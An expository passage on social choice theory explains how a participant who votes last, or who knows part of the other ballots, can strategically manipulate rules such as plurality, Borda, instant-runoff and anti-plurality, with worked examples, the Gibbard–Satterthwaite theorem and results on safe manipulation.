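# How a late or well-placed participant can manipulate aggregated preferences

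## Combining rankings, and what counts as manipulating the result

Preference aggregation combines several parties' rankings, scores or comparisons into a single decision. Committees do this when they shortlist applicants, juries when they judge song contests, and engineers when they train an AI system on many people's judgements. A recurring problem in social choice theory, the field that studies these procedures, is that a participant can sometimes get a result it likes better by misreporting its preferences. A participant who submits last, after seeing everyone else's input, can work out the effect of every possible submission before choosing one, and so has the best chance of finding a false submission that helps it, if one exists.

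### Options, ballots and rules

The basic model has a finite list of m options and a set of participants, meaning anyone (human or machine) whose input counts. Each participant has true preferences, which the standard model takes to be a strict ranking of all the options from best to worst, and submits a report. A report is sincere if it matches the participant's true preferences. A report in the form of a ranking or a vote is a ballot, and the complete list of reports, one per participant, is a profile. A rule is a function that assigns a result to every possible profile. It uses only the reports, because whoever runs the count cannot observe true preferences.

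Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) allows a voting rule to return a set of tied winners, and calls a rule "resolute" if it always returns exactly one. Most real decisions need a single winner, so a tie-breaking convention, such as alphabetical order or the chair's casting vote, becomes part of the rule. One ballot among many changes the result only when the count is close, and the tie-break can then determine whether a voter benefits from misreporting their preferences.

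The common rules are easiest to tell apart on a single set of ballots. The French mathematician and naval officer Jean-Charles de Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, a memoir published in 1784, used 21 electors and three candidates:

| Number of ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts only first places, so A wins with 8 against 7 for B and 6 for C. Borda objected that 13 of the 21 electors put A last. His remedy, now called the Borda count, gives an option m−1 points for each first place, m−2 for each second, and so on down to 0 for last. With three candidates the points are 2, 1 and 0, and the totals are 16 for A, 21 for B and 26 for C. (Borda awarded 3, 2 and 1, which adds 21 to every total and doesn't change the order.) Plurality and the Borda count are both positional scoring rules,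 in which each place on a ballot carries a fixed number of points and the highest total wins. Plurality gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place. The Eurovision Song Contest uses 12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1 for the tenth entry.

Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next surviving option on that ballot, and repeats until some option has a majority. In *The French Connection*, Barnett (2021) ran this count on Borda's ballots. C is eliminated with six first places, all six ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. The same ballots have now produced three different winners under three rules.

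Pairwise-majority rules compare the options two at a time. An option that beats every other by a majority is called the Condorcet winner, after Borda's colleague the Marquis de Condorcet, and a Condorcet rule elects it whenever it exists. Here it is C, which beats both A and B by 13 to 8. Those two counts of 13 add up to C's Borda total of 26 because, as Borda showed, an option's score always equals the votes it collects across all its head-to-head contests. Borda's rule and a Condorcet rule can still elect different winners. There may also be no Condorcet winner. Three ballots reading ABC, BCA and CAB give A a majority over B, B a majority over C, and C a majority over A, and Condorcet rules differ in how they resolve such a cycle.

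Under approval voting, each participant marks as many options as they like, and the option with the most marks wins. Borda's table does not determine the approval winner, because a ranking does not show which options a participant finds acceptable. If all 21 electors approve their top two, C wins with 20 marks. If they approve only their favourites, the count is the same as under plurality voting, and A wins.

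### What counts as a profitable manipulation

Take a rule f and a profile P in which participant i reports sincerely. Let P′ be the same profile except that i reports untruthfully. Then i has a profitable manipulation at P if i truly prefers the result f(P′) to f(P). A rule is manipulable if some participant has a profitable manipulation at some profile, and strategy-proof otherwise. The other participants' reports need not be sincere, because the rule uses only what they report.

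Grossi gives an example with three participants whose preferences are ABC, BAC and CBA. The rule is plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. If all three vote sincerely, each option gets one vote and the tie-break elects A, the third participant's worst option. If that participant puts B first instead, B wins by two votes to one. The participant loses nothing by abandoning C, which would not have won anyway.

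The definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "manipulating a vote". It excludes, for example, a sincere change of mind that alters the result. Barnett describes an instant-runoff election with 17 voters: six rank the candidates ACB, five BAC, four CBA and two CAB. B drops out first, and A beats C by 11 to 6. Before a recount, the two CAB voters come to prefer A and switch to ACB. Now C drops out first, its four ballots pass to B, and A loses to B by 9 to 8 despite having gained support. This is not manipulation, because both sets of ballots were sincere when the voters cast them. But suppose a single participant controls those two votes and has preferred A all along, with B last. Its sincere ballots, ACB, elect B, but if it pretends to favour C and votes CAB, A wins. The two cases involve the same ballots and differ only in the voters' true preferences, so an outsider who saw only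 the ballots could not tell a change of mind from manipulation.

A voter who misreads the form may submit an untruthful report by mistake, and occasionally the mistake will help them. Read literally, the definition of manipulation covers this case, because it compares results and ignores intentions. This matters little when assessing a rule, since the question is whether a helpful untruthful report exists, regardless of why someone might submit it.

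Persuasion and bribery both work by changing other people's reports, through argument or payment, whereas the definition holds those reports fixed. Changing the list of options is a different method again. It doesn't require casting a vote, and it can be very effective under the Borda count. For example, suppose eleven voters are at the points 0 to 10 on a line and each prefers whichever option is nearer. With A at 5¼ and B at 6¼, A wins by 6 points to 5. If someone then nominates C at 8¼ and D at 10¼, the totals become 21 for A, 22 for B, 17 for C and 6 for D. B now wins, although every ballot is sincere and no voter has changed their opinion about A and B.

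### Borda's honest men

Borda justified his points with an argument about merit. If an elector ranks the candidates A, B, C, there is no reason to think B is closer to A than to C, so the gap between A and B should count the same as the gap between B and C. Because electors are equals, a given place should also count the same on every ballot. This argument assumes that electors rank candidates according to their real opinions. An elector may instead put a strong rival to his favourite last to stop him from winning, and Borda's memoir contains no defence against that.

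Borda's contemporaries noticed that voters could manipulate his method. According to Grossi, who cites Duncan Black's 1958 study of committees and elections, Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men." The line does not appear in the memoir. The reply is a concession, because it makes honesty a condition for using the method without providing a way to ensure it.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Grossi writes that the French Academy of Sciences tried the method and dropped it because members could manipulate it. In Barnett's account, the Academy adopted it for membership elections in 1795 on the recommendation of the statesman Pierre Daunou, and Napoleon, by then a member, asked for a review in March 1800. Barnett writes that Daunou carried out the review and turned against the method, but that it survived for some elections. The biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda*,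 relying on a French biography from 1919, says the Academy adopted the method around year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98) and had abandoned it by year VIII (1799–1800). Borda died in February 1799, so on either chronology he cannot have been answering Daunou.

In the passage of his report that Barnett translates, Daunou objected that under Borda's method the comparison between two candidates varies with the number of other competitors and where electors rank them. This is the flaw in the example with C and D above. The passage doesn't discuss dishonesty, but a dishonest elector can exploit the same flaw. By moving indifferent candidates between a favourite and a rival, he widens the gap between the two on his ballot without changing which he ranks higher.

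### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that no acceptable way of counting ranked ballots would prevent manipulation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their theorem applies to rules that are deterministic (the same profile always gives the same result), return a single winner, and accept every possible ranking as a participant's preferences. If at least three different results are attainable under such a rule, the rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship, in which one fixed participant always gets its favourite among the attainable results.

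The theorem requires at least three results that can actually win, so it doesn't apply to a rule that only ever elects one of two candidates, even if the ballot lists ten. The single-winner condition matters because, if options can tie, one first has to specify how a participant compares sets of options. Grossi mentions two conventions, an optimist who judges a tied set by its best member and a pessimist who judges it by its worst.

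One of the many proofs, which goes back to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, uses option sets. A participant's option set contains the results it can bring about by changing its own report while the others' reports stay fixed. If there are two participants, Ann and Ben, Ann's report determines Ben's option set. If the rule is strategy-proof, Ben must always get his favourite result in that set, because otherwise he could gain by lying. The same holds for Ann when Ben's report is fixed.

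Under a strategy-proof rule, Ann's favourite attainable result, x, is always in Ben's option set. Some pair of reports produces x. If Ben submits his report from that pair, Ann can get x by submitting hers. Since the rule is strategy-proof, she must also get x by reporting sincerely.

Ben's option set also depends only on which result Ann puts first. Suppose two of Ann's possible rankings both put x first, but Ben can get z under only one of them. If Ben likes z best and x second, the result is z when Ann submits that ranking and x when she submits the other. If her true ranking is the one that yields z, she can get x, her first choice, by submitting the other.

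Next, the option set must contain either x alone or every attainable result. Suppose it contains x and y but not z. Suppose also that Ann ranks x first and z above y, while Ben ranks z first and y second. Ben gets y. But if Ann pretends that z is her favourite, z enters Ben's option set and he chooses it, which Ann prefers to y.

Finally, the pattern has to be the same whatever Ann puts first. Suppose that naming x leaves Ben only x, while naming y leaves him everything. Let Ann like y best and prefer x to z, and let Ben want z. If Ann sincerely names y, the result is z, so she does better by naming x. Ben's option set must therefore either always shrink to Ann's favourite, which makes Ann a dictator, or always contain everything, which makes Ben a dictator. An induction extends this conclusion to any number of participants. The last two steps each need a third possible result, and nearly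 every step assumes that Ann or Ben can have whatever ranking the argument requires.

Gibbard's own theorem was more general. It covers any deterministic procedure in which each participant picks from a finite set of actions, whether or not those actions are rankings. If at least three results are possible and no participant can force whichever one they want, then some participant can have preferences for which no single action is best regardless of what the others do. Approval voting is an example in which the ballots aren't rankings. Suppose Ann prefers A to B to C, there are two other voters, and ties are broken alphabetically. If one of the others approves only B and the other approves only C, Ann should approve A alone, which makes a three-way tie that A wins. Approving B as well would elect B. If one of the others approves only C and the other approves both B and C, approving A alone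 would elect C, so Ann should approve A and B, which elects B. Neither of Ann's ballots misstates her ranking, but she has to know how the others voted to choose the better one.

Relaxing one of the theorem's conditions can make a strategy-proof rule possible. With two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, since a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. A dictatorship is also strategy-proof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's lie has any effect. Restricting preferences works if the restriction is strong enough. When the options lie along a line and everyone likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite, choosing the median of the reported favourites is strategy-proof. Milder restrictions may not help. Barberà and Peleg showed that the theorem still holds when the options form a continuous space and preferences over it need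 only vary without jumps. A rule can also use chance, for instance by drawing one ballot at random and following it, though Gibbard proved in 1978 that strategy-proof lotteries are all mixtures of rules that depend on one participant and rules that allow only two results.

The theorem guarantees that a vulnerable profile exists, but it doesn't establish how common such profiles are or how much a manipulator gains. In Borda's own example of 21 ballots, no single elector can gain by lying under his count, because C leads B by five points and no elector who would rather see C lose can close that gap alone. Rankings also record only order, so a manipulation that replaces a participant's fourth choice with a nearly identical third counts the same as one that spares them a disastrous outcome.

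The definition compares results with every other ballot held fixed, which amounts to assuming that the manipulator has seen them all. Grossi calls this assumption unrealistic in general but reasonable for small committees or where good polls exist, and otherwise defends it as a worst case. Manipulators who know only part of the picture can do worse than if they knew nothing and voted sincerely. Suppose the seven electors in Borda's example who rank B first know only that C is ahead, and agree to move C from second place to last. C falls to 19 points and B stays on 21, as they hoped, but A, whom all seven like least, rises to 23 and wins.

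## What a participant gains from seeing the other ballots first

The seven electors who moved C to last place knew who was leading but had not seen the other fourteen ballots. If they had, they would have left C in second place, because B could not win. Their seven first places bring B's total to 21 points, and A and C have 42 points between them however the seven rank them. B can therefore do no better than a three-way tie, which A, the seven electors' last choice, would win by alphabetical order.

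### Submitting last, seeing the ballots and having the final word

People who say that voting late is an advantage usually mean that the participant submits after the others, that it has seen their reports, and that none of them can react to what it does. These three conditions do not always occur together.

When ballots are sealed, the order of submission gives no one an advantage. If committee members drop envelopes into a box during the day and the chair opens them at 5:00, a member who votes at 4:59 knows no more about the other ballots than one who voted at 9:00. The order doesn't affect how the rule combines the ballots either, since a profile doesn't record when each ballot was submitted.

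A member who votes first but has already read the ballots the others filled in the night before can do everything the last voter in an open roll call can do, provided the others submit those ballots unchanged. The advantage shrinks if they can still change their ballots, because the member can then only predict their final votes. The others may discover that the member voted insincerely and respond, or they may change their minds for unrelated reasons.

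A participant is last in the full sense when it has seen every other ballot and knows that nobody can respond to its own. Earlier voters may anticipate what it will do and adjust their votes, but once they have voted, it can treat their ballots as fixed.

### Choosing from the option set

Write Q for the reports of everyone else. The last participant's option set is then

O(Q) = { f(R, Q) : R is any report the participant could submit }.

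O(Q) is the set that appeared in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The last participant only has to find the member of O(Q) it likes best and submit a report that produces it. The sincere report also produces a member of O(Q), so lying helps only if the participant prefers another member.

Suppose Borda's 21 ballots are counted under plurality, and one of the six electors who rank the candidates C, B, A votes last. The other twenty have given A eight votes, B seven and C five. A vote for A or C leaves A the winner, while a vote for B produces a tie at eight. If the tie-break favours B, the option set is {A, B}, and the elector does better by voting for B than by voting sincerely for C. If it favours A, the option set contains only A, so the last ballot cannot change the winner.

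The last voter's option set often has only one member, because most contests aren't close enough for one ballot to change the result. Under plurality, a candidate who leads everyone else by two votes before the last ballot has already won. Even with a larger option set, the last voter may gain nothing by lying. If their favourite is tied for the lead with one rival, they can elect either candidate, and they get the better result by voting sincerely.

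Working out the option set is rarely hard for a last participant. Five options allow only 120 different rankings, so the participant can try them all. Under a positional scoring rule, it needs only the running totals to compute the effect of any ballot it might add. *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information* (Reijngoud and Endriss, 2012) extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to cover this. If the published information lets a voter compute the winner for every ballot that voter could cast, a non-dictatorial rule that can elect any of three or more options is manipulable on that information alone. Under plurality or the Borda count, a live scoreboard is therefore as useful to a manipulator as the full set of ballots. It would be less useful under instant-runoff voting, because first-place totals don't show where an eliminated option's ballots will go next.

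A rule is strategy-proof exactly when the last participant can never gain by lying, whoever goes last and whatever the others report. If the rule is strategy-proof, seeing the other reports can't help anyone find a profitable lie, because none exists. If it isn't, then at some profile P some participant i gains by lying. When the others submit their reports from P and i goes last, i sees exactly the reports against which it gains by lying.

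The second half of the proof assumes that participant i can vote last. If the chair always votes last, the rule only has to withstand the chair's lies, although a rule that treats all participants alike and withstands the chair's lies also withstands everyone else's. Voting last gives a participant the knowledge of the other ballots that the standard definition of manipulation already assumes, so it creates no new opportunities for manipulation.

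### Lying without risk

A participant who has seen only some of the reports usually takes a risk by lying, because a lie that helps with one set of unseen reports can hurt with another. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, study participants who refuse to take that risk. Let T be the participant's sincere report, L a lie, K the reports it knows and U the reports it doesn't. L is a safe manipulation if f(L, K, U) is at least as good for the participant as f(T, K, U) for every possible U, and strictly better for at least one. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, had earlier applied the same test to any kind of partial information, represented as the set of profiles the manipulator cannot tell apart.

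For the last participant, only one combination of the other ballots is possible, so every profitable manipulation is safe. Conitzer and colleagues proved that a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no safe manipulation under the Borda count or any Condorcet rule. The same is true of every positional scoring rule if at least 6(m−2) other people vote. In a first-price auction, however, a bidder can manipulate safely without knowing anything about the rivals. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so someone who bids their true value gains nothing even by winning. A slightly lower bid makes a profit if it wins and costs nothing if it loses.

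Opinion polls fall between these extremes, and their use to a manipulator can depend on whether they count the manipulator's own ballot. If a poll reveals only who is winning and leaves out the voter's own ballot, Conitzer and colleagues observe, most rules still give that voter no safe way to manipulate. Under plurality, for instance, the voter's favourite may be tied with the leader, so abandoning it could make it lose. If the poll includes the voter's sincere ballot, however, Reijngoud and Endriss proved that the winner's name can be enough for safe manipulation under plurality, Borda and every other positional rule that gives more points for first place than for second. Say the voter ranks A first and B second, and the poll names C as the winner. The voter then knows that a sincere vote will elect C, provided the others vote as they told the pollster. Swapping A and B raises B's score,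 lowers A's and leaves the rest unchanged, so either C still wins or B does.

*Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* (Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2016) found the same weakness in Copeland and maximin, two well-known rules based on pairwise majorities. The weakness doesn't affect anti-plurality, the positional rule that gives one point to every option except the one ranked last. Each ballot is in effect a veto, and a voter can lie only by lifting the veto from their least favourite option, which might then win. The paper also considers a poll that reveals which option beats which head to head, but not by how much. With enough voters, plurality is immune to safe manipulation based on that information, while Borda is not.

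A more informative poll can reveal that a particular lie won't help, but it never makes a manipulable rule immune at every profile. Suppose that, given a less informative poll, a lie can't hurt the voter and helps at some profile consistent with that poll. If that profile is the actual one, a more informative poll may rule out other profiles but not this one. The lie still can't hurt the voter, and it still helps at a profile the voter considers possible.

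Some governments limit what voters can learn before an election. Mavridis and Ortuño-Ortín cite a 2012 survey of 83 countries, 38 of which had a blackout period for pre-election polls. Missing information also makes the manipulator's calculation harder. For Borda, Conitzer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a safe manipulation exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, even when each ballot hides at most four pairwise comparisons. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports similar results for several other rules that are easy to manipulate with full information. These results concern the hardest instances as the number of options grows, so they offer little protection to a committee choosing among four applicants.

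### How many ballots are enough

Hartman and colleagues measure partial knowledge by counting the ballots a participant knows. A rule's RAT-degree (risk-avoiding truthfulness degree) is the smallest k for which some participant who knows the reports of some k others can have a safe manipulation. No such k exists exactly when the rule is strategy-proof, and the degree is then n, the number of participants. A higher degree means that a cautious manipulator has to see more ballots. If k ballots are enough, so are k+1, by the argument just given for polls.

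For positional scoring rules with n voters and m ≥ 3 options, the RAT-degree is provably at least ⌊(n+1)/m⌋ − 1 and, when n ≥ 2m, at most ⌈n/2⌉ + 1. (The brackets ⌊ ⌋ and ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding down and up.) With 100 voters and five options, the degree is between 19 and 51. The model lets voters abstain and treats a tie between two options as a separate result, which a participant ranks between the two.

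The lower bound comes from showing that enough unseen ballots can always make a lie backfire. Let y be the option that gains the most points from the lie, and let x be an option the participant prefers to y. For each known ballot, suppose that m−1 unseen voters submit "rotated" copies, each made by moving the top option of the previous copy to the bottom. Together these m ballots put every option in every place once, so they give every option the same number of points. Another m−1 unseen ballots cancel the participant's own sincere ballot in the same way. A few more, half ranking x first and y second and half the reverse, then put x and y in a tie for first place. A sincere vote preserves the tie, but the lie makes y win alone, which is worse for the participant. Each known ballot requires m−1 unseen ones, so this construction works as long as the participant knows no more than about one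 ballot in m.

To prove the upper bound, it is enough to find one situation in which a lie is safe. Let Z be the participant's least favourite option and Y its second-least favourite. Suppose the participant has seen 51 of the 100 ballots, and all 51 put Z last, while 49 of them put Y first and the other two put Y second. Even if every remaining ballot put Z first and Y last, Z would finish behind Y. The participant can therefore swap Y and Z on its own ballot without risking a win for Z. The swap takes points from Y, which helps if Y would otherwise tie with an option the participant prefers. For rules that give the last two places equal points, a similar swap higher up the ballot works. Under plurality, the participant votes for its second choice once the known ballots show that its favourite cannot win.

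Plurality is at the top of the range, with a RAT-degree of exactly n/2 + 1 when n is even. A participant who knows half the ballots or fewer can't rule out that the unseen ballots have tied their favourite with the strongest rival, in which case voting for another candidate would elect the rival.

The number of ballots a participant must know to manipulate safely is near its lowest under anti-plurality, between ⌊(n+1)/m⌋ − 1 and ⌊n/m⌋ + 1 for n voters and m options when n ≥ m². With 100 voters and five options, suppose 21 known ballots all veto Z. The remaining 79 vetoes are too few to give each of the other four options 20, so at least one receives 19 or fewer, and Z cannot win. A participant who likes Z least can now move its own veto to its second-least favourite at no risk. Whether plurality or anti-plurality is more vulnerable depends on the kind of information available. Knowing a fifth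 of the ballots can expose anti-plurality to manipulation but not plurality, while a poll that names only the winner can expose plurality but not anti-plurality.

The argument for anti-plurality is a special case of a lemma that applies whenever the last two places carry different points. Choose a number ℓ from 2 to m−1, and write s₁ for the points for last place, sₘ for the points for first, t for the sum of the ℓ highest scores and b for the sum of the ℓ lowest. If n ≥ (ℓ+1)m, swapping the bottom two options can be a safe manipulation once the number of known ballots exceeds

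n × (ℓsₘ − b) / (ℓsₘ + t − b − ℓs₁).

In this construction, the known ballots put Z so far behind the average score of ℓ rivals that at least one of them must beat it. Under Borda, sₘ = m−1, s₁ = 0, b = ℓ(ℓ−1)/2 and t = ℓ(m−1) − ℓ(ℓ−1)/2. The numerator equals t and the denominator 2t, so the threshold is n/2 for every ℓ. The lemma lowers the threshold to n/m for anti-plurality, but Borda's stays at about half the electorate.

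Hartman and colleagues do not establish the exact value for Borda, and their general lower bound of 19 in the example is far below the upper bound of 51. One can narrow the gap by adapting their construction. Under Borda, a ballot and its exact reverse together give every option m−1 points, so one reversed ballot cancels each known ballot, where the general argument uses m−1 rotated ones. Another reversed ballot cancels the participant's sincere ballot, and two more ballots, with x and y in the top two places in opposite orders, create the tie. With k known ballots, this construction takes 2k + 4 voters, so a participant who knows at most n/2 − 2 ballots has no safe manipulation. With 100 voters, Borda's RAT-degree must be 49, 50 or 51.

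### Rules that use only first choices

In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) considers rules that use only each participant's single favourite. He proves that the RAT-degree of such a rule is at most ⌈n/2⌉, again half the electorate, if the rule treats all voters alike, elects any option that everyone names, and still elects the winning option when another voter switches to it.

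Under plurality, seeing half the ballots can be enough for a voter to know that an insincere vote can only help. Suppose there are 100 voters, ties go to the alphabetically first option, and a voter who ranks the options CAB has seen 50 votes for B. C can at best tie with B, and would then lose the tie-break. Voting for A instead can only help, and makes A the winner if the other 49 voters all choose A. Hartman and colleagues get a threshold of 51 ballots rather than 50 because in their model C could still share a tie.

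The general proof for an even number of voters starts by assuming that knowing half the ballots never permits a safe manipulation. Fixing half the ballots must then leave either one possible result or all of them. If it left more than one result but not all, a voter whose favourite had dropped out could safely back a compromise. Yoshimura deduces that there are at least two options, each of which any half of the electorate can force by voting for it together. But if one half votes for the first and the other half for the second, both would have to win, which is impossible.

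The limit fails if any one of the three conditions is dropped. A dictatorship doesn't treat voters alike, and a rule that always elects the same option ignores unanimous wishes; both are strategy-proof and so have degree n. The third condition excludes a stranger rule, which numbers three options 0, 1 and 2, elects any option that everyone names, and otherwise adds up the votes and elects the remainder after division by three. If a participant hasn't seen one of the ballots, the other votes may add up to a multiple of three. The rule would then elect whatever the participant reports, so a lie would lose them their favourite. With four or more voters, nobody can lie safely without seeing all n−1 other ballots. Hartman and colleagues describe a similar rule that uses everyone's reports to select a dictator. It also has degree n−1, but taking part can leave a voter worse off than abstaining.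 They leave open whether any non-dictatorial rule without that defect can exceed ⌈n/2⌉ + 1.

A rule can be manipulable in very few cases and still be safe to manipulate with almost no knowledge of the other ballots. Suppose a group keeps its current policy unless every member votes for the same alternative. Yoshimura cites a 2007 proof by Maus, Peters and Storcken that, when voters outnumber options, this rule has as few manipulable profiles as any rule that uses only first choices, treats voters alike and can elect any option. Yet its RAT-degree is 1 for a group of any size. A member who favours P and sees one vote for Q knows that P cannot win. If they also prefer Q to the current policy, they can vote for Q without risk, and Q wins if everyone else votes for it.

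The median is no longer strategy-proof once preferences can take any form, but it too reaches the ⌈n/2⌉ limit when n is odd. Yoshimura studies a broader family of rules, in which the designer adds n−1 fixed ballots before taking the median. The RAT-degree is then one more than the number of fixed ballots at the left end or the right end, whichever is smaller. If one end has no fixed ballots, a voter whose favourite is there needs to know of only one ballot elsewhere to be sure that the favourite cannot win, and can then safely try for a better result among the remaining options.

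He obtains a similar formula for votes on several items at once, where each item a passes if at least q(a) of the n voters include it. The degree is the smallest of q(a) and n − q(a) + 1 across all items. Suppose eleven councillors vote on a bridge and the road leading to it, and the bridge needs nine votes and the road six. One councillor wants both, but would rather have neither than a road with no bridge. After seeing three ballots without the bridge, that councillor knows the bridge will fail and can safely vote against the road. If the bridge needed only six votes, a councillor would need to see six ballots instead of three.

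When a vote fills several seats, a voter may need to see even fewer ballots to manipulate it safely. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) studies Proportional Approval Voting, in which each voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. A voter can leave off a candidate who is sure to win so that their ballot counts more towards someone on the margin. With n voters and k seats, knowing ⌈n/k⌉ ballots can make this safe, but knowing ⌊n/(k+1)⌋ − 1 never does. For 100 voters and ten seats, 10 ballots can be enough and 8 never are. Flattening the points to 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on raises the number that is never enough from 8 to 14, but it also raises the size of the smallest group of like-minded voters guaranteed some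 representation from 10 to 20.

### What this means for a place in the queue

In an open roll call, each voter has seen all the earlier ballots, so a participant can sometimes lie without risk even before the last position. With 100 voters and five options, this can become possible at the 52nd position under plurality and at the 22nd or earlier under anti-plurality. Under Proportional Approval Voting with ten seats to fill, it can happen at the 11th.

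These figures leave out a weakness of voting early. The definition of a safe manipulation compares the lie with the truth while holding the unseen ballots fixed. If later voters see the lie, they may vote differently than they would have after a sincere vote, and the guarantee no longer holds. Only the last participant avoids this problem in every open vote.

These are all worst-case results. A RAT-degree of 21 means that some set of 21 ballots can make a lie safe, but other sets of 21 may not. In the anti-plurality example, all the known voters vetoed the same option, and if they had spread their vetoes evenly, the participant would have learned much less. Hartman and colleagues show how much this distinction can matter with an auction in which the highest bidder pays their own bid minus a fixed discount. Suppose the discount is 20 per cent and a bidder values the item at 100. If they know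 that one rival has bid 110, they can safely bid 115, since an honest bid would lose and they would pay only 92 if they won. The auction therefore has a RAT-degree of 1. Knowing that one rival has bid 50 doesn't help in the same way, and if the definition required that any known bids be enough, the RAT-degree would be n−1.

A high RAT-degree also does not deter a voter who is willing to take a chance. A voter who has seen ten of a hundred ballots and thinks their favourite will almost certainly lose may abandon it anyway, and will usually be right to do so.

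## How a single last ballot changes a Borda result

In a hiring committee whose members report their rankings in turn, the last member already knows all the others, as Holliday and Pacuit (2019) note in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*. Suppose such a committee has five members and four applicants, and the first four members have submitted these ballots:

| Ballot | A | B | C | D |
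|---|---|---|---|---|
| B>A>C>D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B>A>D>C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B>C>D>A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A>C>D>B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The fifth member's true ranking is A>B>C>D. Three of the ballots open to that member lead to three different results:

| Last ballot | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C>D (sincere) | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 | B wins |
| A>C>B>D | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | A and B tie |
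| A>C>D>B | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | A wins |

All three ballots put A first, so A's total is always 10 and only B's total changes. Moving B down one place takes away one point, which only produces a tie, but moving B to last place takes away two points and A wins. Ranking a strong rival below its sincere place to lower its score is called burying.

The fifth member cannot get C or D elected. Ranking C first would bring it to 8 points, and ranking D first would bring it to 6, while B has 9 even if ranked last. The option set is therefore {A, B}. Of the 24 possible ballots, 18 elect B outright, four produce a tie between A and B, and two (A>C>D>B and A>D>C>B) elect A outright. If the committee breaks ties alphabetically, the four tying ballots also elect A, so the milder lie A>C>B>D is enough.

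### Testing whether an option can win

Ten options allow 3,628,800 different ballots, but the last participant doesn't have to try them all. Let m be the number of options and S(x) the total that option x has from the other ballots. To find out whether the last participant can make option c the sole winner, list c's rivals from the highest S to the lowest and call them r₁, r₂ and so on. The participant can do it exactly when

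S(c) + m − 1 > S(rⱼ) + j − 1 for every j from 1 to m − 1.

The left side is c's total if the last ballot ranks c first. On the right, the last ballot gives the strongest rival 0 points, the next strongest 1, and so on up to m − 2 for the weakest. In the committee, A can win with 7 + 3 = 10 points, against 9 + 0 for B, 5 + 1 for C and 3 + 2 for D. C can't win, because it reaches only 5 + 3 = 8 points and B already has 9.

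The participant applies the test to the options in its order of preference, starting with its favourite, and stops at the first one that passes. If the rule includes a fixed tie-break, then before listing the rivals, the participant subtracts half a point from each one that would lose a tie with c. The rest of the test is unchanged.

This is a version of the "greedy" method in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989), which builds a ballot from the top down. It puts c first, then fills each place below with a rival that can take it without stopping c from winning. If no remaining rival can take the next place, c cannot win. The paper counts a tie for first place as a win, so to make c the sole winner, each rival has to stay strictly behind. In the committee, A has 10 points with first place on this ballot. Second place would take B to 11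 but C only to 7, so C can go there. Third place would bring B level with A, so D goes there and B comes last.

The method never looks ahead, but its early choices cannot ruin later ones. Suppose it gets stuck with some rivals still unplaced, although some other ballot W would elect c. Let u be the unplaced rival ranked highest on W. The other unplaced rivals are all below u on W, so u gets at least as many points from W as it would from the next open place on the unfinished ballot. The unfinished ballot ranks c first, so c gets at least as many points from it as from W. Since c beats u with W, c also beats u with u in the open place. The method could therefore have placed u there, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

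A similar argument shows why the strongest rival can always go last. Suppose a ballot that elects c gives a stronger rival more points than a weaker one. Swapping the two lowers the stronger rival's total and raises the weaker rival's to no more than the stronger rival's old total, which c was already beating. Repeating such swaps produces the order used in the test, so if that order doesn't elect c, no ballot does.

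Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the greedy method works for any rule that elects the option with the highest score, provided that an option's score never falls when the manipulator ranks more rivals below it. Plurality, Copeland and maximin all meet this condition. For a positional scoring rule that gives s₁ points for last place, s₂ for second-last and so on up to sₘ for first, the test becomes S(c) + sₘ > S(rⱼ) + sⱼ for every j. Under plurality, c needs at least as many votes as r₁ before the last ballot.

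The choice of scale can change what the last participant can do. Elections in the Pacific state of Nauru use the Dowdall system, which Fox and Bruyns (2025) describe in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. The system gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 1/4 for fourth. On this scale, the committee's first four ballots give B 3.25 points and A 2.25. Even if the fifth member ranks A first and B last, A finishes with 3.25 points and B with 3.5, so the fifth member cannot change the winner.

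### Three options, and four

Burying is much weaker with only three options, where a single voter cannot replace one sole Borda winner with another sole winner they prefer. Macmillan's *Manipulability and the Borda Count*, part of a textbook chapter on voting, states this result as a theorem.

To prove it, suppose X is the sole winner when the voter is sincere, the voter prefers Y to X, and Z is the third option. Totals are whole numbers, so X leads Y by at least one point. The voter's sincere ballot must be Y>Z>X, Y>X>Z or Z>Y>X. The first gives Y two points more than X, the most any ballot can, so no lie reduces X's lead over Y. The other two give Y one point more than X, so the best lie, Y>Z>X, gains Y only one point on X and can at most produce a tie.

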